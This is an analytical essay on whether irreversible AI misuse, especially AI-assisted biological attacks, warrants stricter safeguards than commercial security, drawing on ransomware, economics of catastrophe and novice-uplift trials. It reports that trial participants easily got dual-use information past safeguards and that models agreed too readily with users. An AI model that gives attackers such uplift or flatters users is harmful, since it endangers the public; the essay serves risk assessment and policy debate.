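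An eavesdropper can record encrypted internet traffic and read it long afterward, once a new technique or a more powerful computer breaks the encryption. The sender can switch to stronger encryption in the meantime, but that protects only new messages. Many systems use a fresh key for each conversation and then delete it. This protects past conversations if a thief later steals the owner's long-term key, but not if someone breaks the mathematics the two sides used to agree on the fresh key. The victim may also not know that anyone recorded the traffic, and so never begin to recover.

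After an AI model gives a dangerous answer, the developer can close the user's account and block the jailbreak, but it cannot take the information back or cancel it like a stolen card number.

Stolen cryptocurrency is recoverable in principle, since each token still exists and someone controls it, but in practice much of it disappears. About $3.6 billion of the Binance money was still unfrozen on 12 November. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that within days of the theft, the hackers were making thousands of apparently automated transactions to hide where the money came from. The analysis firm Elliptic found that they also created worthless tokens and traded them on decentralised exchanges, so that the money never passed directly from the thieves' wallets to the receiving wallets.

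Binance could repay its customers without recovering the stolen money. But an FBI official told reporters that North Korea relies on large cryptocurrency thefts to fund its illicit weapons programme, and repaying customers does not take that funding away. Some of the harm may eventually fall on people with no connection to Binance.

### Deaths after hospital attacks

Schneier warned that security would become a matter of life and death, and in hospitals it already has. Staff use computers to read scans, look up allergies and dispense drugs. An attack on the University of Vermont Medical Center disabled the technology the hospital used to deliver chemotherapy.

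The best current evidence on deaths comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* by Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026). They matched a database of ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 with claims from Medicare, the US government insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Their main question was whether an attack made patients already in the hospital more likely to die there.

The researchers compared patients who were in each attacked hospital when staff discovered the attack with patients who had arrived in the previous five weeks and left before the discovery. Very sick people stay longer, so the patients in a hospital on any given day are more likely to die than those who have already gone home, even without an attack. To account for this, the researchers made the same comparison for the same dates at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked. The estimated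 effect of the attack is the gap in death rates at the attacked hospitals minus the gap at the others. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Attacks on hospitals raised the death rate among patients who were there at the time by 1.27 percentage points, compared with an average rate of about 3.7 per cent. This is a relative increase of 34 per cent, or about one additional death for every 79 patients. The increase was 1.40 points, or 38 per cent, when the comparison group was hospitals that would be attacked at least five weeks later.

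These estimates are uncertain. The margin of error puts the first between roughly 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowers that estimate only to 1.15 points but makes it less statistically secure. *Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some attacks may have hastened deaths that were only weeks away. Even so, the design is much stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, because hospitals cannot choose when criminals strike, and Neprash and colleagues found nothing in a hospital's patient numbers or death rates that predicted the timing.

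Ransomware kills few hospital patients compared with other causes of death. SecureWorld (2024), a cybersecurity news site, reports the team's earlier estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. The total is probably higher because many hospital patients are not on Medicare.

By business measures, the hospitals recovered well. They treated 17 to 24 per cent fewer patients in the first week of an attack but were back to normal within three weeks. According to McGlave and colleagues, nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients who had to go elsewhere, and had no detectable increase in deaths. Britain's National Health Service coped similarly with WannaCry. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients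 a day, but that activity across the whole service did not change significantly.

### When society can carry on

People already tolerate some irreversible harm from failures in commercial security. Hospitals still use ordinary software without having to prove that it is secure, even though attacks on it have probably killed patients. In response, McGlave and colleagues call for minimum security standards and better planning for attacks, which fall far short of a guarantee of security. If the possibility of an irreversible failure were enough by itself to require a guarantee, hospitals would need one as much as AI developers would.

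Tolerating a small number of irreversible losses can be reasonable when the alternative would also lead to deaths. If hospitals waited for provably secure software, they would have to do without electronic records and modern scanners in the meantime, and some patients would die for lack of them. That is a reason not to hold hospitals to that standard, even though patients never agreed to the risk, and even if society has accepted the deaths from security failures mainly because few people know about them.

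Reversibility is also a poor test because even a kind of loss that is usually reversible can do lasting harm if it is large enough. Money is the easiest loss to reverse, but if the thieves had taken most of what Binance held, the company could not have repaid its customers, and many of them might have been ruined.

In both the Binance and hospital cases, recovery depended on help from people and institutions that the attack had not affected. Binance had its own reserves, and other platforms froze some of the stolen money. Patients could go to another hospital nearby. Scale therefore matters partly because a large enough harm also disables whoever would normally help. A severe epidemic could fill the neighbouring hospitals at the same time, and their doctors and nurses would get sick too.

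## How the calculation changes when one failure cannot be undone

Human extinction, a world war and a death caused by ransomware are all irreversible, but they leave very different numbers of people able to respond. Some of the best-known arguments for extreme caution are about extinction, and they are much weaker when applied to a terrorist attack.

### Three kinds of irreversible harm

The word "irreversible" is too broad to settle much by itself. The legal scholar Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards.

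Some harm is irreversible only for its victims. When a ransomware attack contributes to a patient's death, the family's loss is permanent, but the hospital reopens and other hospitals can prepare better. Catastrophic harm kills thousands or millions of people but leaves a society that can rebuild. Civilisation cannot recover from the worst harm, because everybody dies or the survivors never regain what they lost.

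In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom sorts risks in a similar way, by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. He classes a car theft as endurable for the owner and a genocide as terminal for the people it destroys, although humanity survives. He reserves the term "existential risk" for a disaster that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He counts the world wars, the Black Death and AIDS as endurable for humanity, but stresses that an endurable disaster can still be horrible and unacceptable.

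Humanity would probably survive an engineered epidemic, as it has survived every past epidemic. But Bostrom includes a "doomsday virus" among the ways humanity might go extinct, so nobody can be completely sure whether this kind of misuse would be survivable.

### How a small yearly risk adds up

Suppose the chance of a certain disaster is *p* each year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*. If the years are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one disaster is

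1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The formula also applies to recoverable failures. A bank with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a serious breach also has a 39.5 per cent chance of having one within 50 years, but it can repay its customers and carry on. The chance that a failure ever happens matters much more if the failure would be catastrophic. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent over 50 years requires a yearly chance of no more than about one in 5,000.

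It may also be wrong to measure risk one developer at a time, because a standard that looks strict for one company can leave a large combined risk. If ten developers each have a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of enabling a disaster, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is 39.4 per cent.

Both assumptions behind the formula could be wrong. Failures at different companies may coincide, for instance because the same jailbreak works on several models, and the chance of at least one failure would then be lower than the formula implies. The yearly chance could also rise as models become more capable, or fall as defences improve. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening would be just under 2 per cent.

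### Learning from failure

Commercial security depends on trial and error. Bostrom argues that this approach cannot work for existential risks, because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors." People have to anticipate new threats and pay to prevent them before seeing any damage. He also expects markets to provide too little prevention, because it benefits even people who don't pay for it.

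Almost by definition, people cannot learn from their own extinction, but they can learn from disasters they survive. Bostrom himself lists Chernobyl, the Bhopal gas leak, influenza and AIDS among the hazards that people have learned to manage by trial and error. If an AI-assisted attack killed 10,000 people, developers and governments would change their rules, and the next attacker would probably have a harder time. The objection to learning this way is that many people have to die first, and it gets stronger the more people an attack could kill, but it remains a matter of degree.

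People can also learn from failures that stop short of the disaster, such as the jailbreaks that a red team finds. Bostrom's argument against waiting for an extinction to happen is therefore compatible with repeatedly attacking and repairing the safeguards.

Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because people have to act on the best estimate they can make at the time. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer, who cannot excuse a reckless release by pointing out afterwards that nobody used the model to build a weapon. Deciding whether a release is reckless still requires estimating the probability of such misuse.

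### The value of keeping options open

Economists have another argument for caution that does not depend on a catastrophe. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Their standard example is wild land that its owner can develop now or later but can never restore once it is developed.

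*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) presents the argument as a choice over two periods. Suppose developed land earns $10 million in the first period and $60 million in the second. Wild land earns nothing in the first period, and in the second it will turn out to be worth either $100 million or nothing, with equal probability.

An owner who considers only averages expects the wild land to be worth $50 million in the second period. Developing it would bring in $60 million in that period, so the owner builds at once and earns a total of $70 million. An owner who waits learns what the wild land is worth before choosing. Half the time the owner keeps it wild and gets $100 million, and half the time the owner builds and gets $60 million. The average is $80 million, so waiting is better by $10 million even though it gives up the first period's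 income.

Option value is the gain from being able to choose after learning more. Here it is $20 million: the $80 million average minus the $60 million the owner would get by leaving the land alone at first but fixing its later use in advance. In general it is

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. This difference is never negative, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk.

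Publishing a model's weights is the AI developer's closest equivalent to building on wild land. A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, but not the other way round. By the same argument, a developer has reason to start with hosting if waiting will reveal something important about the danger.

Waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. *Quasi-Option Value*, a 1985 note by Hanemann and Fisher, points out that the original result assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. AI only partly fits this assumption. A developer can test beforehand whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, but may discover some uses and abuses only after outsiders have the weights. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for delay holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can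 fail when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

Precautions can be irreversible too. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as hard to recover as the losses it is meant to prevent. Its example of an irreversible investment is a fishing fleet, which has few other uses. Similarly, a developer that builds an expensive, specialised security system before knowing whether the threat is real gives up the option to spend that money elsewhere if it isn't.

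Option value is useful for deciding when to make an irreversible choice, such as releasing a model's weights. It is much less useful for deciding how reliable a hosted model's filters should be, since the developer doesn't choose when an attack succeeds. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein recommends that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. He argues separately for special precautions against catastrophes, partly on the grounds that people fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is.

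### When the largest events do most of the damage

Estimating that expected loss requires some idea of how often very large events happen. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, use weight and wealth to explain why this is difficult. No one weighs as much as ten average adults, so one person barely affects the total weight of a crowd. But one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined, so wealth has a heavy, or fat, tail.

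In many heavy-tailed records, the chance that an event exceeds size *x* falls roughly as *x*^−*k*. The exponent *k* determines how quickly large events become rare.

| *k* | Frequency of events 10 times larger | Frequency of events 100 times larger | Total harm in each tenfold size range, compared with the range below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | about 1/25 | about 1/630 | 0.4 times as much |
| 1.0 | 1/10 | 1/100 | the same |
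| 0.7 | about 1/5 | about 1/25 | twice as much |

When *k* is 1.4, attacks that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people are about 1/25 as common as attacks that kill 100 to 1,000. Each is about ten times as deadly, so together they cause about 40 per cent as many deaths. When *k* is 0.7, the larger attacks are about a fifth as common and together cause twice as many deaths. The largest events then dominate the total, and if there were no limit on their size, the average would be infinite. In practice, an average calculated from past events will jump whenever a record-breaking event occurs.

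Terrorism provides one of the better-studied examples. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. For attacks that killed at least ten people, they found an exponent of about 1.4. (They report it as 2.4 because they measure the density, which describes how common each exact size is and has an exponent one higher.)

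They then removed the attacks of 11 September 2001 from the data and estimated the chance of at least one attack that large during the 40 years. Those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest attack, yet the estimated chance was still between 11 and 35 per cent. The range is wide partly because several mathematical curves fit the data about equally well but imply different probabilities for the rarest events.

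If the same pattern continued, the chance of an attack killing 30,000 people would be roughly 0.5 to 1.7 per cent over a similar period. But most attacks in the database involved bombs or guns, which stop killing when the explosives or bullets run out. Clauset and Woodard warn that the lack of good predictive models is especially serious for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

Epidemics seem to have a heavier tail. In 2020, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined 72 major epidemics from the past 2,500 years and estimated an exponent below 1. The true average is finite because an epidemic cannot kill more people than exist, but a few epidemics account for most of the deaths. Ancient death tolls are very uncertain, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact exponent.

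Data breaches can also have heavy tails. Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette estimated in 2010 that the number of personal records lost in a breach had a tail exponent of about 0.7. By that measure, breaches have a heavier tail than terrorism, yet businesses still treat them as a cost to manage. A heavy tail alone therefore doesn't justify judging AI misuse by a different standard from commercial security.

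The kind of loss matters as well as the shape of the tail. A breach of 100 million records is not necessarily 100 times as costly as a breach of one million, which is why Johansmeyer rejected the large estimates for the MOVEit theft. But a hundred times as many deaths is at least a hundred times as bad. Losses can therefore stay manageable when the number of records stolen has a heavy tail, but not when the number of deaths does.

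Shared weaknesses help produce these extremes, as Geer argues about computer networks. He adds that spare copies protect against random faults but not against an intelligent opponent, who can exploit the same weakness in every copy. He recommends mechanisms that do not fail for the same reason. Similarly, an AI developer gains little from a second classifier if the same jailbreak fools both.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

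The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about extreme events can make cost-benefit analysis unworkable. His theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) starts from the ordinary assumption that an extra dollar matters more to people the less they have. Economists measure this with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, and Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value. With that value, someone whose consumption halves gains four times as much from an extra dollar as before.

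Suppose the possible outcomes follow a bell curve. If people knew exactly how wide the curve was, they could treat very extreme outcomes as practically impossible. But they have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, and it may be wider than they think. Allowing for that possibility turns the bell curve into a heavy-tailed distribution.

In Weitzman's model, the probability of an outcome falls as a power of its severity, but the value of an extra unit of consumption in that outcome grows exponentially. This growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. More data clarify the middle of the distribution, but no finite amount thins the tail enough to make that value finite.

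Weitzman did not think that society should spend an infinite amount. He avoided the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and linked that minimum to the value society places on its own survival. The result depends heavily on that value. If survival is worth 1,000 times a person's consumption, Weitzman calculated, people would give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to eliminate a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ended life. If it is worth 100 times, the same formula gives 33 per cent.

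He puts the value for an individual life at roughly 100 and expects the value for civilisation to be much higher, but he cannot measure it. Leaving out the tail is also a choice, because it treats small, uncertain probabilities as exactly zero.

His main example was climate change, but he listed biotechnology, pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other candidates. In his view, the only legitimate way to avoid the problem is to have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

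### Nordhaus's reply

Another climate economist, William Nordhaus, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), arguing that the theorem requires special conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) illustrates the issue with a rule about how far from an earthquake fault people must build. Suppose a planner who ignores earthquakes rarer than once a century settles on 100 metres. If the best distance barely changes as the planner considers rarer and rarer earthquakes, the tail does not matter much. The dismal theorem describes the strange case where the best distance rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles.

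A heavy tail produces this result only if people are sufficiently averse to risk and losses have no effective limit. Nordhaus thinks the theorem's assumptions about near-total losses are unrealistic. They imply that humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept some very small risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

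Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include policies. If nobody can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, the enormous expected loss from them should not affect what anyone does. Similarly, an AI developer can prevent only the attacks that depend on its model. If an attacker could get the same help from an open-weight model, making a hosted model safer would do little to reduce the expected loss, however large that loss was.

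Nordhaus examined output per head in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to see whether economic disasters had a tail heavy enough for the theorem. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.36, with a margin of error of 0.75, for declines of more than 70 per cent. He concludes that an exponent of 3 would make the expected value infinite only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which he considers implausibly high.

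That threshold seems to be one too high. Nordhaus's formula uses the exponent of the density, but he measured the exponent for the chance of exceeding a given size. Correcting for this gives a threshold of 3 for an exponent of 3. Most of his estimates are still well above Weitzman's value of 2, but the estimate for the largest declines is not, given its margin of error. A record of national disasters since 1950 also contains nothing close to the collapse of civilisation, which is the case that matters for the theorem.

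Nordhaus's argument about infinity is stronger than Weitzman's. Nobody acts as though avoiding the smallest chance of disaster justified any sacrifice, and a rule that required this would be impossible to follow. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular technical form. His more modest point still holds that analysts should not ignore an extreme outcome just because its probability is small and hard to estimate. Nordhaus agrees that people need to stay alert to such events.

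### The ruin argument

Taleb and colleagues go further and argue that a society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as inevitable. A gambler who keeps making bets that each carry even a small chance of ruin will eventually go bankrupt and have to leave the game. In the same way, they argue, a society that repeatedly accepts small chances of total destruction will eventually be destroyed.

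They add that ruin lasts forever, which makes the harm infinite. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis does not apply and that anyone proposing an action that risks ruin must first show with near-certainty that it is safe.

The first part of the argument uses the same formula as the table of yearly risks, and has the same weakness. If the chance of ruin is one in 10,000 on each occasion, the total chance is 63 per cent over 10,000 occasions but only 0.5 per cent over 50. The total approaches certainty only if people keep taking the risk without limit and the risk does not shrink quickly enough. A society might therefore survive a temporary danger that it accepts while it builds better defences.

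The second part breaks down when every option carries some risk of ruin. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) objects to strict precaution because precautions create risks of their own. Suppose that releasing an AI model slightly raises the chance of an engineered pandemic that ends civilisation, but that withholding it delays vaccines that might stop a different one. The expected loss is infinite either way, so the calculation cannot guide the choice. Comparing the probabilities would help, because it would favour whichever option made ruin less likely.

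Taleb and colleagues argue that people can treat some risks as practically zero, because life on Earth has survived natural variation for more than three billion years. If the current situation carries no real risk of ruin, a new technology that introduces one is clearly worse. But that record covers natural events, and the world already has nuclear weapons and people who can modify viruses without AI.

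Sunstein does accept weaker forms of precaution. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Under that wording, governments can act before they have proof but should still consider the cost.

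Taleb and colleagues also apply their rule only when harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin. They recommend ordinary risk management for everything else. They consider the potential harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited, but want severe restrictions on genetically modified organisms. Weitzman, who shared their concern about heavy tails, thought a disaster from modified crops extremely unlikely because evolution has already tested countless genetic combinations. That argument may not apply to a pathogen that somebody designs to cause harm. The disagreement also shows that the choice of precautions depends heavily on first deciding whether ruin is possible.

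### What a limited mass-casualty attack would justify

Humanity would survive an attack that could kill at most a million people and would learn from it, so Bostrom's objection to trial and error does not fully apply. The limit on deaths also removes the infinite losses in the dismal theorem and the ruin argument. But yearly risks still add up, delaying irreversible releases still has value, and the expected loss is still very large.

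The expected loss alone can justify strong protection. Weitzman roughly values a life at 100 times a person's annual consumption, or $5 million for someone who consumes $50,000 a year. At that value, an attack that killed a million people would cost $5 trillion. If the chance of such an attack were 0.1 per cent a year, the expected loss would be $5 billion a year, and reducing the chance to 0.01 per cent would be worth up to $4.5 billion a year. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophes from their model, but a government can still compare costs and benefits if it counts every victim's loss, not just the company's.

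This reasoning supports a much stricter standard than a developer would choose to protect its own finances, but the standard still has limits. If a safeguard cost more than $4.5 billion a year, or blocked medical research that would save more lives than the safeguard did, society would be better off with a different one. Some people will object to putting a price on lives at all, especially when the victims never agreed to the risk. They can reasonably demand stronger protection on grounds of fairness without claiming that the harm is infinite.

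The available quantity of a poison limits how many people it can kill, but a contagious pathogen reproduces, so nobody can set a maximum in advance with the same confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a pathogen attack is 0.1 per cent a year, and that one in a hundred such attacks would cause human extinction while the others would each kill a million people. The expected toll would be about 1,000 deaths a year from the survivable attacks and about 80,000 from extinction, even without counting future generations.

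The small chance of extinction therefore accounts for almost all of the expected deaths in this example, even without any infinite values. If that chance were one in 10,000 instead of one in a hundred, the expected toll from extinction would fall to about 800 deaths a year, slightly less than the toll from survivable attacks. The result thus depends heavily on a probability that nobody has measured, and past epidemics are a limited guide to it because none was designed to kill as many people as possible.

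## From a model's answer to a mass-casualty attack

Even a jailbreak that completely defeats a model's safeguards can lead to a mass-casualty attack only if the user wants to kill many people and then does a lot of difficult, illegal work, most of it away from a computer. How often a safeguard failure would end in catastrophe depends on how hard that work is and how much easier a model makes it.

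### The stages of a biological attack

Someone has to form the intent to attack, plan the attack, obtain materials, produce the weapon and release it where it will harm people. If any stage fails, so does the attack. Its overall probability is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, each of which is the chance of passing one stage given that the attacker has passed all the earlier ones:

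P(attack) = P(intent) × P(planning) × P(materials) × P(production) × P(release)

The table gives made-up chances for someone who already has the intent, and shows how different kinds of help would change the result.

| | Planning | Materials | Production | Release | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 20% | 5% | 30% | 0.15% |
| AI makes planning certain | 100% | 20% | 5% | 30% | 0.30% |
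| AI makes production four times as likely | 50% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.60% |
| AI makes every stage 1.4 times as likely | 70% | 28% | 7% | 42% | 0.58% |

Perfect help with planning only doubles the total risk, because planning isn't the main obstacle. Help with the hardest stage could increase the risk much more. But small improvements multiply across stages, so a model that helps a little with every stage can be about as dangerous as one that helps a lot with production.

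Multiplying each stage's average success rate for the whole population would understate the chance of a successful attack, because people who pass one stage tend to be good at the next. Suppose 10 of 100 would-be attackers are skilled and have a 50 per cent chance at each of four stages, while the other 90 have a 1 per cent chance. The average chance at each stage is 5.9 per cent, and multiplying the four averages gives a success rate of about one in 83,000. The true rate for the group is about one in 160, nearly all of it from the 10 skilled attackers.

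Attackers can also try again. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of producing a weapon on each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, unless the police or an accident stops them first.

The chain gives the chance that one person succeeds. To get from there to expected harm, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how wars between smaller powers might change the danger from AI, multiplies three quantities: how often people attempt catastrophic terrorism, how often they succeed, and how severe a successful attack is. It concludes that such wars would probably raise the success rate, partly because AI would help with planning. Its conclusions about the other two quantities are less certain, and it treats biological attacks as the most uncertain case.

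### Novices at a computer

Researchers can't test these stages on real attackers, so they give harmless or partial versions of the work to volunteers. Several of the newest trials use novices, because they have the most to learn from a model.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of difficult biology problems. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and each did coding tasks under just one of those conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

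Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a margin of error from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, so the result does not show that a novice with a chatbot knows more than a virologist. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the participants did not know how to use them well.

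Safeguards did little to slow participants down. Almost 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for both research and weapons.

Models can also answer questions that are supposed to require practical experience. In 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risks, published a test on troubleshooting failed virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took it, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Written expertise in biology is therefore much easier to get than it was a few years ago, though these tests don't cover any of the physical work.

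### Novices in a laboratory

In the largest public trial of that work, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked independently on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

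The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial shows roughly what happens when that safeguard fails for every user over eight weeks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6-fold. If AI had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect the effect.

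Other measurements favoured AI. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the other group. Those who succeeded with AI grew the cells about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it uses much more of the data.

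Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found a cause of failure other than a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice. Some commentators had taken the trial as proof that such knowledge protects society from amateurs. In one task, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and only 12 completed the task, so almost four in five seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. But the notebooks recorded only 29 people using an approach that could have worked, which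 puts the success rate among them at 41 per cent.

The other 31 had gone wrong before their manual skill mattered, and the models had often given bad advice. The 29 may also have been more capable than the rest, so 41 per cent probably overestimates how well everyone would have done with good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They reasonably expect future trials to find more uplift, but confirming this will take another laboratory trial.

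In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them argue that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic skills. Their argument rests on professional judgement, but the trial gives it a little support. Inexperience stopped most participants, but five people finished the core tasks without AI, with at most 156 hours in the laboratory and nobody to teach them.

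Neither kind of trial tests whether someone could carry out an attack. The laboratory tasks covered part of the production stage, and participants worked in a well-equipped room without having to hide, buy anything or plan a release. A real attacker would have to do all three, but might have more than eight weeks and a stronger motive to keep going.

### What developers have found

AI companies run their own tests before they release a model. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic found novices did notably better at planning how to acquire biological weapons when they used Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. They add that this result contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. Earlier trials of this kind typically had only eight to ten participants.

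AI companies have grown less willing to rule out that their models could seriously help an attacker. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic kept the same stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that the model did not need the next level. It also admitted that it was unsure how uplift in tests translates to the real world, and that it had a limited understanding of who the attackers might be, partly because governments keep some of the relevant information secret.

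When Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up the experts' research but confused novices. The models agreed too readily with the user, left out details and showed poor strategic judgement. Both companies have released stronger models since, so these findings are better evidence of who benefits most than of how much help current models can give.

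In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, all involving scientists. The cases do not establish that any of the scientists meant to hurt anyone, since legitimate research and weapons research can look alike. They are still evidence that trained people ask models for help with hazardous biology, and a trial with novices reveals little about how much a model helps people with training.

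### Two attackers who fell short

Past attacks were rare, and they failed to reach catastrophic scale for different reasons. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway. Transformer puts the toll at 14 dead and 50 severely injured. The cult had money and trained chemists, and it clearly wanted to kill many people. It had also tried to make biological weapons, but that effort caused no known deaths.

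David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, told Transformer that the Aum cult never worked out where and how to release the sarin. According to Transformer, the original plan could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Aum got through the intent, materials and production stages of the chain but did badly at release.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and remain the country's deadliest biological attack of modern times. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence could not prove the case by itself. If the FBI was right, the attacker had far more skill than almost anyone a chatbot could train. But the attacker does not seem to have wanted as many deaths as possible, because the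 anthrax came in envelopes and some of the letters told their readers to take penicillin.

Aum seems to have lacked skill at the last step, and the letter writer seems to have lacked the wish to kill many people. Someone with both would have been much more dangerous. The main dispute is whether AI makes that combination more common.

### Whether skill or intent is the bottleneck

One view is that biological attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet such attacks almost never happen. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that having the skill does not necessarily mean wanting to use it. On this view, giving more people the skill may change little.

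People who want to kill usually choose simpler methods. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds that terrorists have preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many feared AI threats remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

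Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the opposite view in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he argues that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people. He worries that there may be many of them, and that if they get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it." He adds that people who already have expertise could do more damage than before. On this view, society has been safe because few people have both the skill and the motive for such an attack, and AI could give the skill to those who have the motive.

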